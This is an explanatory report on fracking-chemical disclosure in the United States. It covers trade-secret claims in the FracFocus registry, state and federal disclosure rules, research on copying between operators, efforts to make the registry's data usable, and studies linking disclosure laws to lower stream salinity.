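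Most of the rest was sand and other proppants. A job uses so much more proppant than other additives that a few secret proppants can dominate the total. For everything except proppants, multiplying the average mass of a secret record by the number of records gives about 728 million pounds in 2014 and 719 million in 2022, almost no change. The 2014 figure equals the total for all secret material that year, so either companies hid almost no proppant in 2014 or the average accidentally includes some. Underhill and colleagues also found no statistically significant trend in the total mass of secret material other than proppants.

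Proppants still matter for health because manufacturers now coat some of them with resins that can be toxic, and secrecy claims often cover these coatings. The split between proppants and other chemicals is also imperfect because it relies on ingredient names, which are often vague.

The number of secrets per job seems to have fallen. Excluding proppants, Underhill and colleagues counted 149,141 secret records in 2014 and 43,595 in 2022, which is about 5.4 per job in 2014 and 3.4 in 2022. The drop may be a real benefit of the systems approach that a count of forms would miss. It may also be an artifact of the format, since a company that pools its chemicals can combine several secrets on one line.

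### Counts since 2022

Secrecy claims were still common in 2024. Open-FF's *Recent FracFocus Disclosures* (2024) found 4,066 secret records in the 1,289 forms that companies published between August 18 and September 12, 2024, or about 3.2 per form. Open-FF's *Holes in FracFocus* (2024) found that 14.0% of all ingredient records in the registry were secret as of June 2024.

In February 2026 Gary Allison of Open-FF, who worked on the Underhill study, told a conference in Pittsburgh that in every state he showed, at least three quarters of forms contained a secret. PA Environment Daily printed the talk in *PA Shale Gas & Public Health Conference* (2026). For Pennsylvania, Allison reported secrets in 75% of forms and 200 million pounds of unidentified material. These figures combine many years of forms, so they don't show whether companies have recently become more or less secretive.

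Later changes to FracFocus have not been aimed at trade secrets. FracFocus opened a new data site in December 2023 and began accepting information on water sources the next month. Since March 2025 it has accepted forms for wells outside the oil and gas industry, according to FracFocus' *Non O&G Wells*. By May 2026 the registry held more than 200,000 forms, according to Open-FF (2026).

### What pooling costs researchers

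The systems approach also prevents researchers from checking forms by comparing a product's ingredients from one form to the next, because it pools the ingredients. The Harvard team had used this comparison to catch companies treating the same foaming agent differently. Open-FF did the same with a product called Plexsurf 240e and found at least 40 versions of its ingredient list. Only one of the eight most common versions listed an alkoxylated alcohol, at 15% of the product. Researchers also can't tell from pooled forms which supplier is responsible for a secret, so Underhill and colleagues had to leave systems-approach forms out of their ranking of suppliers.

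Pooling is also a problem in an emergency. If one additive spills before workers mix it into the fluid, a doctor or cleanup crew needs the ingredients of that product, not a list for the whole job. Konschnik and Dayalu anticipated this need when they recommended the systems approach, adding that states should keep the authority to demand a list of ingredients for any particular product.

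## Who checks a trade-secret claim, and what disclosure costs innovators

In Texas, a company that wants to keep a fracking chemical secret says so on the disclosure form. The state doesn't ask for reasons, and the claim usually stands. Only the owner of the land where the well is located, the owners of adjoining land and state agencies may challenge it, and they have two years from the filing of the well's completion report. Landowners have to make their case without knowing the chemical's name, and the state attorney general then decides whether it counts as a trade secret.

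Other governments have tried stricter rules. Wyoming makes companies justify each claim to a state agency. California and Colorado do not treat a chemical's name as a trade secret, but both still protect how much of each chemical goes into a product. The federal government wrote a rule for federal and tribal land in 2015, but it never took effect.

### Wyoming puts the burden on the state

In 2010 Wyoming became the first state to require companies to disclose their fracking chemicals. Companies had to give the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission each chemical's name, CAS number and concentration before and after each job. To keep a formula secret, a company had to send the commission a list of the ingredients and an explanation of why the formula was a trade secret. If the commission's supervisor agreed, the list stayed out of the public file.

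The supervisor often agreed. Earthjustice's *Disclosing Fracking Chemicals In Wyoming* counts some 50 approved requests, covering more than 190 chemicals. In November 2011 four groups, including the Powder River Basin Resource Council, asked for the hidden information. They asked twice more over the next three months, but the supervisor kept refusing, arguing that a rival who knew the ingredients could reverse-engineer the product. Represented by Earthjustice, the groups sued in March 2012 over 38 of the approvals. Halliburton joined the case on the state's side.

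In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court reversed a trial judge who had ruled for the state after asking only whether its oil and gas supervisor had acted reasonably in withholding records. If the state refuses to release a record, the requester may go to court, and the judge must decide independently whether the information is a trade secret. The supervisor, along with any company that joins the case, has to prove that it is. The judge can examine the disputed material in a closed hearing so that the case doesn't reveal the secret.

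The court couldn't tell how the supervisor had reached any of the decisions. The file held company requests "the truth of which cannot be tested in a meaningful way", and it didn't show which information the supervisor had relied on. The supervisor had a sensible six-factor test, borrowed from New York, with factors such as how widely people knew the information and how hard it would be to duplicate. The test doesn't help much, though, when the only evidence is a letter from the company requesting secrecy.

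The court also narrowed the definition of a trade secret for public records. The usual definition, which applies in lawsuits between competitors, is very broad. The judges instead adopted a federal definition that covers only "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" used in making goods and produced by innovation or substantial effort. They reasoned that Wyoming's records law favors openness, and that the broad definition would leave nothing for the law's separate exemption for confidential commercial information to cover. A company that failed the narrow test could still claim that second exemption.

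The law firm Orrick titled its note on the ruling *Pyrrhic Victory For Parties Seeking Fracking Fluid Disclosures*, and the judges did leave open the main question of whether the name of a single ingredient can be a trade secret. Halliburton and the commission argued that a competitor's chemists could work out a formula from some of its ingredients, the wells where a company had used it and the local geology, even without the quantities. The groups disagreed, and both sides had experts. The court sent the dispute back for a judge to hear the evidence.

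The parties settled in January 2015, so no judge ever resolved the issue. According to Earthjustice's *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure*, the settlement requires companies to give detailed information showing why each chemical's identity qualifies for secrecy, including how unusual the chemical is in the industry and why its name would help a rival deduce the formula. By the time of the settlement, the state had granted more than a hundred exemptions, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Suit Results in Overhaul of Wyoming Fracking Chemical Regs* (2015). Companies had 90 days to reapply for them, or they could switch to the systems approach. In *Deal Requires Firms to Justify Fracking Trade-Secret Claim*, Halliburton maintained that the earlier approvals had been proper.

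It isn't clear how many exemptions survived. Trickey and colleagues found that most Wyoming forms from 2016 through 2018 still withheld something, but a company could have given up most of its claims without changing that count.

### California and Colorado publish the names

California's Senate Bill 4, signed in September 2013, lists information that can never be a trade secret, including the identity and CAS number of every chemical in an additive and the concentration of each additive in the fluid. A supplier may still claim that the exact makeup of its product is secret, but it has to give the makeup to the state anyway and support the claim with evidence like that in Wyoming's six-part test. If a member of the public asks for the information, the regulator notifies the supplier and releases it unless the supplier goes to court within 60 days. This puts the burden on the company, whereas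 in Texas a neighbor has to act to get a chemical's name released.

Secrecy claims almost disappeared from California's forms, as "The 2016 change of form meant to reduce trade-secret claims" described. Companies continued to fracture wells there, so at least some suppliers evidently kept selling to them. But California's fracking jobs were much smaller than those in Texas or Pennsylvania, so a supplier may have had less to lose by revealing what it used there.

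Colorado went further in 2022. Its legislature had concluded that oil and gas companies often didn't know what was in the products they were using, so it divided the reporting between them and their suppliers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348* (2022), the main terms, which took effect on July 31, 2023, are these:

- Anyone who supplies or uses a product in underground operations must give the state the product's trade name and the name and CAS number of every chemical in it, at least 30 days before first selling or using it. This applies even to chemicals that the company considers secret.
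- If a manufacturer won't tell its customers what is in a product, it must tell the state directly.
- Within 120 days of starting work on a well, the operator must report which products it used and how much of each.
- The state combines the two filings into an alphabetical list of chemicals for each well and posts it within 30 days. The list leaves out the trade names and the amount of each chemical in a product.
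- The state may not protect any chemical's name or CAS number as a trade secret. Formulas and processes keep their protection.

This is the pooled format from FracFocus, with the state doing the pooling. Companies can't write "proprietary" in place of a name, so there are no secrecy claims over names to challenge. The public gets every name but not the quantities, which a toxicologist would also want. A name stays hidden only if a company doesn't file, and many companies failed to file.

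In May 2025 four advocacy groups compared the state's new website with FracFocus, where Colorado companies also have to report. The website had chemical lists for only 439 of at least 1,114 wells, or 39%, according to Physicians for Social Responsibility Colorado's *Extensive Lack of Compliance with Colorado Oil and Gas Chemical Disclosure Law* (2025). Twenty of the 31 companies operating these wells had no lists there. Chevron and its subsidiaries ran 377 of the 675 wells without lists. The groups estimated that companies failed to report at least 30 million pounds of chemicals in the law's first 21 months. They could identify the wells without lists only because FracFocus separately recorded which wells companies had fractured.

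The groups couldn't tell who was at fault, since one missing filing from a supplier can hold up the list for every well that used its product. The state regulator's guidance, *Chemical Disclosure Chemical Manufacturer And Operator Responsibilities*, describes the law as shifting detailed disclosure to manufacturers, but operators must still report which products they used. Chevron was therefore only partly right if, as an opinion column in Colorado Politics (2025) reported, it held that manufacturers should do the reporting. The regulator hadn't enforced the law. The groups estimated that the minimum fines would be more than $37 million if operators were responsible.

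*Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part One*, in the Pagosa Daily Post, reports that many operators finally filed in the summer of 2025. Allison of Open-FF told the paper that the longer lists of chemicals were "an indication the process is starting to work". Regulators apply the law to the fluids used to fracture a well but not to those used to drill it, and a commentary in the Kiowa County Press objects to this exclusion. The critics' reading seems better, because the law covers products for "downhole operations", which it defines as production operations conducted underground, and its preamble mentions drilling.

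### The federal rule that never took effect

The Bureau of Land Management oversees oil and gas wells on federal and tribal land. Its March 2015 rule would have required companies there to report their chemicals, normally through FracFocus, within 30 days of finishing a job. Withholding a chemical would have required an affidavit from a senior officer of the operating company stating, among other things, that the information wasn't public, that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals couldn't easily discover it by reverse engineering.

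The company would have kept the secret names, but the bureau could have demanded them. If the bureau rejected the claim, it could have published the names after ten business days' notice. Outsiders would have had no procedure for challenging a claim. A freedom-of-information request wouldn't have helped them much, because federal agencies have to release only records they hold. The Wyoming groups could sue for the names because the state had collected them.

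Several states and industry groups sued to stop the rule. A federal judge in Wyoming blocked it in 2015 and struck it down in June 2016. He ruled that Congress had not given the bureau authority to regulate fracking, relying partly on the 2005 law that removed most fracking from the Safe Drinking Water Act. The government appealed, but after the change of administration in 2017 the bureau decided to repeal the rule. The appeals court threw out the judge's decision without deciding whether he was right. The bureau completed the repeal that December, and a federal judge in California upheld it in 2020. The trade-secret provisions had little effect on the outcome.

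### Doctors and emergency crews

Some laws give medical and emergency staff access to trade-secret information because a doctor treating a poisoned worker can't wait for a court to rule on the claim.

| Rule | Who holds the withheld information | Who can challenge a claim | Access for doctors and emergency crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company | Landowners at or next to the well; state agencies | Companies must tell them when they need it |
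| Wyoming | The state | Anyone to whom the state refuses the record | No separate right in the rules the court described |
| California | The state (recipes only) | Anyone who requests the information | Names are public; the state must have a procedure for sharing recipes |
| Colorado | The state (which chemicals are in which product) | No claim over names is possible | Names are public; emergency agencies receive each well's list |
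| Federal rule of 2015 | The company, unless the bureau demanded it | The bureau | No separate right |

Pennsylvania's 2012 law gave doctors a right to learn secret ingredients, but only if they agreed to keep them confidential. The state's supreme court struck down that arrangement in 2016.

Disclosure may also come too late. In Colorado the operator has 120 days to file, the state has 30 days to post the list, and the operator then has another 30 to send it to local fire and emergency agencies. A fire department could wait about six months after work begins. The state should already know each product's ingredients by then, so it could answer a hospital's call much sooner, but the law doesn't require it to. The law defines "health-care professional" but gives these professionals no specific rights.

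### What rivals learned in Pennsylvania

Oil and gas companies say that disclosure lets competitors copy their ideas and so discourages companies from developing new ones. (AI companies make a similar argument about their training data, as "California's training-data law and the xAI lawsuit" explains.) The best evidence for this view comes from *Learning by Viewing?*, a study of Pennsylvania shale gas wells by Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018, revised 2020). The study cites an earlier survey in which research managers in the petroleum industry rated secrecy effective for protecting 57% of their process innovations, compared with 37% for patents.

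The effect of disclosure is usually hard to measure because outsiders don't know what companies were doing before they had to disclose it. Pennsylvania was an exception because companies had to report their chemicals to the state from February 2011, though rivals had great difficulty seeing the reports at first. To read the paper copies, someone had to make a records request, wait three or four weeks for an appointment and then look at about 25 documents a day. At some offices a fifth of the documents were missing when the visitor arrived. The alternative was a subscription database that was sometimes 18 months or more out of date. In April 2012 the state made companies use FracFocus, where anyone could read the forms.

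Fetter and colleagues obtained the old files and had research assistants type them up, which took about 1,800 hours. In a later draft (2021), they report that only 267 of their 4,862 wells depended on these files. The recipes for the other wells came from FracFocus, where companies posted forms a median of 113 days after the job for wells fractured before April 2012 and 49 days after for later ones. Most of the study's power therefore comes from the dates when individual forms went online.

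Suppose an operator is planning a well in June, when only some of the wells its rivals fractured that spring have forms online. If the whole industry is drifting toward the same chemicals, the new well should resemble the wells with and without forms about equally. If the operator is copying from the forms, the new well should look more like the wells that have them. Simply comparing wells before and after April 2012 couldn't separate these two explanations.

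To compare two wells, the study calculates the share of the first well's mix made up of chemicals also present in the second (A), and the share of the second well's mix made up of chemicals also present in the first (B). The similarity score is AB/(A + B − AB). It is 0 if the wells have no chemicals in common and 1 if they use the same set. With shares of 80% and 60%, the score is 0.48/0.92, or about 0.52.

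Pairs of wells with different operators scored about 0.19 to 0.20 lower on similarity than pairs with the same operator. When the earlier well's form was already online, this gap narrowed by 0.009 to 0.013, or about 5–7%. With 11.8 million pairs, even an effect this small is statistically significant. Sharing a fracturing contractor raised similarity by 0.101, roughly ten times as much, so a good deal of knowledge was probably passing between operators even without the online forms.

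The small effect is also fragile. The test of contractors' role covers 5.8 million pairs with different operators, and in it visible pairs were about 0.01 *less* similar than hidden ones. This test uses a different sample and different statistical controls from the main one, but Fetter and colleagues don't discuss the change of sign. One result in the 2021 draft fits copying better. Wells within 35 kilometers of each other were slightly more alike than distant wells when the earlier form was visible, but not when it was hidden.

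### Better wells and fewer experiments

The results for gas production are larger. Fetter and colleagues estimated each operator's productivity, then measured how closely each new well resembled recent wells, giving more weight to those of productive operators. New wells that resembled these operators' visible wells tended to produce more gas, but resemblance to their hidden wells made no detectable difference. The study reports 7.6% more gas per foot of well for each doubling of (1 + the similarity measure), but its published coefficient of 0.0756 implies 5.4%, since 2^0.0756 is 1.054.

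The study gives the example of an otherwise average well in northeastern Pennsylvania, run by an operator called Hunt. If the well moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile in its resemblance to good visible wells, its predicted six-month output would rise 29%, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot. The same move in fluid volume would raise predicted output by 16%.

A referee pointed out that this is puzzling, because a good mix of chemicals ought to work just as well for an operator that hit on it by chance as for one that copied it from a public form. Fetter and colleagues suggest that the forms also revealed where each recipe had worked, which helped operators use it on similar rock. In the 2021 draft, copying was linked to higher productivity only when the earlier well was both visible and in the same region of the state. Halliburton made a similar argument in Wyoming, that ingredients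 reveal more when a rival also knows the wells and the geology. Another possible explanation is that operators that study their rivals' forms are better at other things too. The draft says of the productivity result, "We do not claim a causal interpretation".

To measure innovation, the study compared each well's chemicals with those of the previous 1,000 wells and called the mix an experiment if it didn't belong to any cluster of similar mixes. Experiments fell from 6.6% of wells before April 2012 to 3.8% afterward. Among the most productive quarter of operators, they fell from 10.3% to 3.5%, and other companies became more likely to copy the experiments that these operators still ran. This pattern is consistent with leading companies experimenting less because rivals could copy their work.

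The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks. The "before" period lasted only seven months, and the most productive operators ran just 11 experiments in it. The posting dates don't help here, because all companies came under the new rule at once. Experiments might have become rarer anyway as companies learned which mixtures worked in Pennsylvania's shale. The decline also wasn't universal, since operators in the second most productive quarter went from 2% to 3%.

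The study's data are also limited to chemicals that companies named with a valid CAS number. Pennsylvania still allowed secrecy claims, and the share of its forms containing one rose, as "FracFocus from voluntary website to state requirement, 2011–2015" described. If companies began to hide their most unusual ingredients, some experimental mixes would have looked ordinary in the data, so part of the apparent drop in innovation could be a rise in secrecy.

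Fetter and colleagues published a version of their paper in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2017. Steck lists the full paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Fetter and colleagues don't estimate whether society gained or lost overall. More gas from each well is a benefit of copying, but they have no good way to value the experiments that companies didn't run.

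The study gives the industry's argument some support, because operators seem to have found useful information in each other's forms. But that information was public, so its value isn't evidence that the names companies withheld deserved protection. Many secrecy claims also come from suppliers, whose interests differ from those of the operators in the study. An operator that copies a rival by buying the same Halliburton additive gains at the rival's expense, but Halliburton makes a sale. To justify keeping an ingredient secret, a supplier would need to show what a competing supplier could do with the ingredient's name, which is roughly what Wyoming has required since the settlement.

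## Searching the registry, and who used it

Companies named most of their ingredients on FracFocus, but at first the names were hard to study. Visitors to the early site could look up a well and open its form as a PDF, but they couldn't search the forms for a particular chemical until June 2013 or download the data in bulk until 2015. Before that, anyone who wanted to compare wells had to turn thousands of PDFs into a database.

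### One well at a time

To get companies to volunteer their data, the groups behind FracFocus agreed to publish it only one well at a time, according to *Transparency about fracking chemicals remains elusive* by WHYY, a Philadelphia public broadcaster. Dan Yates of the Ground Water Protection Council told WHYY that the site was for people who lived or worked near a well and wanted to know about it.

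This only helped if the well was listed on the registry's site. *FracFocus*, a 2012 post by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, describes a Bloomberg investigation of eight states. The investigation found that companies had failed to list almost half of the wells they fracked from April 2011, when the registry opened, through that December. When a mother in suburban Denver wanted to know what companies were injecting near her children's school, state regulators sent her to FracFocus, which had no information on those wells.

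Someone who found a form couldn't easily compare it with others. Konschnik and colleagues give the example of TSC-6755, a product that prevents mineral scale. At least seven forms marked it "proprietary", while dozens of others listed both its ingredients, one of which was table salt. A neighbor with one of the "proprietary" forms couldn't search for the forms that listed the ingredients.

People also couldn't demand the whole database, because the groups that ran FracFocus held that public-records laws did not apply to them. In Ohio, state law let neighbors challenge a trade-secret claim, but companies could file with FracFocus instead of the state. Konschnik and colleagues pointed out that when a company did this, neighbors could not appeal to the state agency because it didn't have the records.

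### SkyTruth's bot

SkyTruth, a small nonprofit in West Virginia, monitors industry using satellite images and public data. Its staff estimated that copying the FracFocus forms by hand would take six years and cost about $90,000 at minimum wage. Instead, SkyTruth's Paul Woods spent about three months writing a bot that collected the new PDFs every night and put their contents in a searchable database.

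In 2012 SkyTruth published data from more than 27,000 forms for wells fracked between January 2011 and August 2012. SkyTruth's *Disclaimer* says that the data were full of spelling mistakes and invalid CAS numbers, and that many wells were missing. It also says that companies had kept about 21% of the records secret. That is nearly twice the share EPA later found for a similar period, so SkyTruth and EPA probably counted secrets differently. SkyTruth published the flawed data anyway so that other people could measure the problems and help fix them.

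People quickly found uses for the database. SkyTruth used it to calculate disclosure rates in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and found that some companies were still fracking with diesel fuel. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory used it to study how much water goes into producing natural gas as a transportation fuel. The Smithsonian made an interactive map of shale gas wells, and a consulting firm that analyzes data for the industry also used the database. Konschnik and colleagues used it for some of the searches behind their 2013 critique.

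The bot stopped working in June 2013, when FracFocus launched version 2.0. The new site let visitors search by date, chemical name or CAS number, but it blocked automated downloads. The first block lasted 24 hours and the next 48, and after that the site blocked the bot permanently. Yates said automated searches might overload the system and slow it down for the public.

That was a reasonable worry, but a single bulk file would have solved it by replacing tens of thousands of separate requests. Yates told WHYY that the council had the technical ability to release the full data, and that the decision was up to the industry and the states. So the agreement with companies seems to have been the main obstacle. SkyTruth and another environmental nonprofit, FracTracker, spent part of 2014 trying to negotiate access, but had no deal by that summer.

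### How EPA read 39,000 PDFs

The Ground Water Protection Council did give EPA its forms in March 2013, but it sent them as PDFs. A table in a PDF is really a set of lines and characters placed on a page, so a computer can't easily tell which number belongs in which column. EPA describes how its contractors recovered the tables:

1. They converted each PDF to a spreadsheet with commercial software.
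2. A script looked for the first cell containing a date, which was normally the date of the fracking job, and read the other details of the well in order from there.
3. Long entries sometimes spilled into extra cells and threw off the order. The script then found its place again by looking for the longitude, which is always a negative number in the United States.
4. For the ingredients, the script searched for column headings and read down each column. Companies usually wrote a product's name only once, so the script copied it onto each line below until a new name appeared.

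If a company had added a column or left out a field, the script could skip the form or put information in the wrong place. It extracted nothing from 606 forms and only the well's details from another 1,513. EPA lost the ingredients from 12% of North Dakota's forms, compared with 5% nationally.

Duplicate forms caused another problem. A company that filed preliminary figures and then a corrected form couldn't remove the first one. EPA found 228 forms that companies had updated, in one case 588 days after first filing. It kept the most recent version of each, which it could identify from the computer file's date. That date didn't appear on the PDFs the public could download, so an outside researcher with two versions of a form might not have known which was newer.

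EPA published its analysis in March 2015, two years after it received the forms. The same month, the Bureau of Land Management chose FracFocus for its rule on fracking on federal land. SkyTruth objected in *Federal Bureau's Rule on Fracking Violates President's Open Data Policy* (2015) that the government had no authority to make FracFocus deliver the upgrades it had recently promised. According to DeSmog, an environmental news site, the group also argued that the choice violated an order by President Obama to make government data machine-readable. SkyTruth was right about the lack of authority, but FracFocus opened its data later that year, and the federal rule never took effect.

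### The bulk download and WellExplorer

FracFocus (2022) says it began releasing its data in bulk "due to public demand". The first version was a database backup. WellWiki's *FracFocus Chemical Data Technical Information* explains that to read it, users had to install Microsoft SQL Server, restore the backup and export the tables. In 2017 FracFocus added a format that opens in ordinary spreadsheet software. In November 2021 it announced that it would update the files five times a week instead of twice a month.

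The download made it much easier to combine FracFocus with other data. In *WellExplorer*, Wetherbee, Meeker and colleagues (2020) describe a website that links the registry to information about toxic chemicals. They downloaded records for 134,900 wells, containing about 3.3 million entries, and found 1,276 different chemicals with CAS numbers. They looked up these numbers in T3DB, a database of toxic chemicals and the proteins they act on in the body.

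A resident can enter a zip code and see the nearest wells and the ingredients used at each. A researcher can search for wells whose ingredients affect a particular gene or hormone. Wetherbee and colleagues hoped residents would use the site to decide which chemicals to test for in their own water wells.

The team identified 34 ingredients that act on estrogen pathways, 8 that act on testosterone pathways and 51 that act on hormone pathways in general. These labels are broad. For example, the team searched T3DB for proteins described with the word "estrogen" and included every biological pathway containing one of them. An ingredient counts if it acts on any protein in such a pathway, whether or not it mimics or blocks estrogen.

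The site's maps also show how many wells use these ingredients, but not the amounts. Alabama stands out for its high share of wells with ingredients that act on estrogen pathways. But in EPA's data from 2011 to early 2013, the median Alabama job used about 38,000 gallons of water, compared with 1.5 million nationally. A state with a lower share of such wells could easily be injecting far more of the same chemicals.

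WellExplorer can provide toxicity information only for ingredients that have valid CAS numbers and appear in T3DB. Wetherbee and colleagues say that only a handful at each well do. It shows nothing about the toxicity of ingredients that are withheld as trade secrets, have mistyped CAS numbers or are missing from T3DB, and a resident could mistake the lack of information for a sign that those ingredients are safe.

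### How Open-FF repairs the data

Gary Allison's Open-FF project, which FracTracker sponsors, tries to fix the records. By May 2026 the bulk download held more than 6 million chemical records. Open-FF says this collection "is NOT a database", because hundreds of companies have filled in the forms in several formats and with varying care. Halliburton alone appears under more than 80 names, including "Hallibuton", "Halluburton" and "HES", so a search for the correct spelling would miss many of its products. Open-FF uses a translation table to add a column that gives all these variants the same name.

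Chemicals are harder because the name and the CAS number may disagree. In EPA's data, some companies had entered the number for table salt (sodium chloride) next to the name "sodium chlorite", a bleaching agent. EPA assumed the number was always right. Open-FF checks both the name and the number against reference databases and records its best guess of the chemical's identity. It labels trade-secret claims separately, so users can tell a deliberate omission from a mistake.

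A person has to do some of this work. Open-FF's *Dealing with changes in open-source packages* explains that companies keep filing new forms, so Allison must either apply old decisions to new records, where they may not fit, or review the whole collection at every update. Open-FF also flags duplicates and other questionable records so researchers can leave them out.

The PDFs give percentages but not weights. Open-FF works out the weights from the amount of water and water's share of the fluid:

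- Mass of the whole mixture = mass of the water ÷ water's share
- Mass of an ingredient = mass of the whole mixture × the ingredient's share

Suppose an oil well used 1.1 million gallons of water, and the fluid was 88% water and 0.023% ethylene glycol by weight, which are typical percentages in EPA's data. At about 8.34 pounds per gallon, the water weighed about 9.2 million pounds. Dividing by 0.88 gives 10.4 million pounds for the whole mixture, and 0.023% of that is about 2,400 pounds of ethylene glycol.

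Open-FF describes its results as maximums because companies report the top of the range on a product's safety data sheet. If the sheet lists ethylene glycol as 10–30% of an additive, the company reports 30%, and the true mass could be a third of the calculated one. The result isn't always a maximum, because if a company overstates water's share, the calculated mass of the whole mixture is too low, but this error is usually small. About half of the records in the bulk download now include a mass, which Open-FF uses to check its calculations.

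The bulk download leaves out ingredients from forms filed before June 2013, so Open-FF also provides data from the old PDFs. Allison compared SkyTruth's archive with the current site, running only about four searches a minute to avoid overloading it. Open-FF's *Connecting a huge PDF library with a bulk download* reports that 140 forms in the archive had disappeared from FracFocus. Nobody outside FracFocus would have known this without SkyTruth's copies. Some of the missing forms may have been preliminary versions, which companies could remove after the 2013 upgrade.

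### Chemicals covered by the drinking-water law

Open-FF made it practical to check every form against a list of chemicals. In 2023 Underhill and colleagues, who also used Open-FF to study trade secrets, looked for chemicals that the Safe Drinking Water Act regulates and found 28. Between 62% and 73% of forms listed at least one, depending on the year. On the original site, they would have had to open every form to find this out.

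These figures describe what companies put into wells and aren't evidence that any of it reached a water supply. Without the 2005 exemption, companies would probably have needed permits for these jobs, but wouldn't necessarily have had to stop using the chemicals. The true share of jobs is probably higher than 62–73%, because companies hide at least one ingredient on most forms, and some of the hidden ones may be on the list.

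Open-FF still considers the registry underused, and its *An open source project to make the fracking industry's chemical disclosures accessible* attributes this to the errors and the mixture of formats. Adam Peltz of the Environmental Defense Fund is more positive, calling it "one of the best national repositories of oil and gas data" in a statement on the registry's own site. Both can be right, since few other industries publish data this detailed, but researchers have had to do a great deal of work before they could use it.

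### EPA's drinking-water study

EPA relied heavily on FracFocus to identify the chemicals for its 2016 assessment of fracking and drinking water. The forms it analyzed covered jobs only up to February 2013, and FracFocus had changed its form twice by the time the final report came out.

EPA also used the forms to add up how much water companies used, and got a total of about 92 billion gallons from 37,796 forms. The forms were less helpful on where the water came from, because they had no field for it. Only 29% gave any information about the source, and 68% of those listed only "fresh", which describes the water's quality, not its origin.

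EPA (2016) named several gaps that kept it from fully assessing the risk. Information about where fracking and related activities took place was often uncollected, unpublished or "prohibitively difficult to aggregate". The chemical information was incomplete too, as the agency's briefing slides acknowledged. But the slides also listed gaps that had little to do with FracFocus:

- the quality of groundwater and surface water before and after fracking
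- what happened to fluids after a spill
- the locations of underground drinking water and of sites that handled wastewater

Even a complete and searchable registry would have given EPA only part of the data it needed to find out whether fracking had contaminated a water source. Besides a list of what companies had injected, EPA needed water samples taken before and after the job.

### Inspectors and emergency crews

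There is much less evidence about state inspectors. According to FracFocus, 27 states required or allowed companies to report through it by 2022, but this doesn't show whether state officials read the forms. The best evidence is still the survey by Dundon and colleagues, in which some agencies reported using the forms to catch violations. The agencies were describing their own work, and the survey predates most of the improvements to the data.

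Nobody seems to have published a count of the violations inspectors have found through FracFocus, or of the resulting fines. Some of the clearest examples of people using the forms to check on companies come from outside government, such as SkyTruth's finding about diesel and the advocacy groups' comparison of FracFocus with Colorado's website.

The evidence on emergencies is even weaker. SkyTruth argued in 2015 that the lack of usable data would hurt emergency responders and doctors, but it gave no example. Downloading thousands of forms would not help a fire crew much when a single product spills, especially since companies often file weeks after the job.

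Even a filed form may leave out information a doctor needs. Texas required companies to give contact details for whoever claimed a trade secret, so that medical staff could find out what the chemical was. Konschnik and colleagues found that the FracFocus form had no specific place for these details, and that most forms with secret ingredients didn't include them.

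## What disclosure changed at the wells

After states made companies disclose their fracking chemicals, streams in fracking areas became less salty relative to nearby streams. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities*, estimate the drop at 9–14%. They used records of 154,324 fracked wells in 16 states and 325,351 measurements of surface water from January 2006 to September 2019. Their study is the best evidence that disclosure helped the environment despite the missing chemical names and bad data.

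No disclosure form lists these salts, though. They come up from the rock in a well's wastewater. If disclosure caused the drop, it probably did so by making companies handle their wastewater more carefully.

### Salt as a fingerprint

The water that comes back up a fracked well is mostly injected fluid at first, but over time more of it is natural brine from the deep rock. This brine is high in bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. These salts reach streams if a company spills its wastewater or dumps it untreated. Unlike some of the organic chemicals in fracking fluid, they don't break down, so a sampler can still detect them years later. Agencies were already measuring them before the disclosure laws, so the researchers could judge companies without relying on the companies' own reports.

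An earlier study, *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2021), found very small increases in barium, chloride and strontium near new fracking wells. All four salts rose somewhat more 91 to 180 days after drilling began, when wells bring up large amounts of wastewater. Even then, concentrations stayed well below toxic levels.

### Comparing neighboring watersheds

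A wet year or a change in road salting could alter a stream's saltiness at the same time as a new law takes effect. To allow for this, Bonetti and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in watersheds (areas that drain to a common outlet, about 230 square miles on average) that had at least one fracked well before the law with the change in nearby watersheds that never had fracking.

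Suppose chloride in a watershed with fracking rises from 20 to 21 milligrams per liter after the law, while in a neighboring watershed without fracking it rises from 20 to 23. The first watershed has become saltier, but it is about 9% less salty than if it had followed its neighbor. In the study, this would count as a 9% drop.

The design is "staggered" because the laws took effect at different times, from August 2010 in Wyoming to March 2015 in Kentucky. A national change, such as a better drilling technique, is unlikely to coincide with all of these dates, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the laws. This protection is limited because 11 of the 16 laws took effect within about sixteen months.

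The model gives each monitoring station its own baseline and adjusts for season, rainfall and temperature. One version compares watersheds across a state, and the other only within the same sub-basin, where streams should be more alike but there are fewer to compare.

| Salt | Readings | Change, comparing within states | Change, comparing within sub-basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 188,329 | –18% | –11% |
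| Barium | 72,703 | –9% | –6% |
| Strontium | 48,536 | –4% | –4% (not significant) |
| Bromide | 15,783 | –10% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |
| All four together | 325,351 | –14% | –9% |

Bromide had by far the fewest readings, so the study could have missed a real drop. But the two bromide estimates have opposite signs, so they are weak evidence that bromide fell.

Some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream of fracking, and any salt that reaches them would hide part of the effect. When the team used only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the overall drop grew to 15–18%. The abstract of a revised version, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, gives the range as 9–17%.

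The timing also fits. Watersheds with and without fracking followed similar trends before the laws. The trends diverged in the first year after a law took effect, and the gap widened in the second year and then stayed fairly constant.

### Cleaner wells, and nearly as many of them

To tie the change to individual wells, Bonetti and colleagues looked at monitoring stations within 15 kilometers of a well and probably downstream of it. The spike in salt that appears 91 to 180 days after a new well was 22% smaller under the disclosure laws.

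A 22% drop in every well's contribution is hard to reconcile with the overall drop of 9–14%, because fracking would have to supply about 40–65% of a watershed's salt for both to be true. The same researchers had called fracking's effect very small. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since many small contributions can add up and the 22% covers only one three-month window. Still, the study is more convincing about the direction of the change than about its size.

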